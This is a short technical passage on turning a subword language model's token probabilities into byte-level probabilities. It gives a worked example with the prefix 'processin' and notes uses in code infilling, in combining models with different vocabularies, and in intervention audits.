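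Suppose a prompt ends in "processin". With invented numbers, the model might give the single token "processing" a probability of 0.6 at the start of the word, and the pair "process" and "in" a probability of 0.001. Both produce text that starts with "processin", for a total of 0.601. Only the first continues with *g*, if the model never puts a *g* after that pair. The probability of *g* is therefore

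$$P(g \mid \text{processin}) = \frac{0.6}{0.601} \approx 0.998$$

whereas feeding the model the pair and asking for the next token would give *g* a probability of zero. On coding tasks where the model fills a gap in the middle of a program, removing this distortion improved results by 18%.

The conversion also lets researchers combine predictions from models with different vocabularies, because all of the models can now output bytes. An auditor could use it to compare interventions fairly, for example by swapping "Greece" for "France" in a subword model and in a byte model, then measuring the change in the probability of the same bytes in both.

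Converting a subword model's token probabilities into letter probabilities loses information. The probability of "d" is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that start with "d", so it doesn't determine the individual probabilities of "door" and "darwaza". An audit of the model's input bindings would give the same result as before, because the conversion changes only the output.
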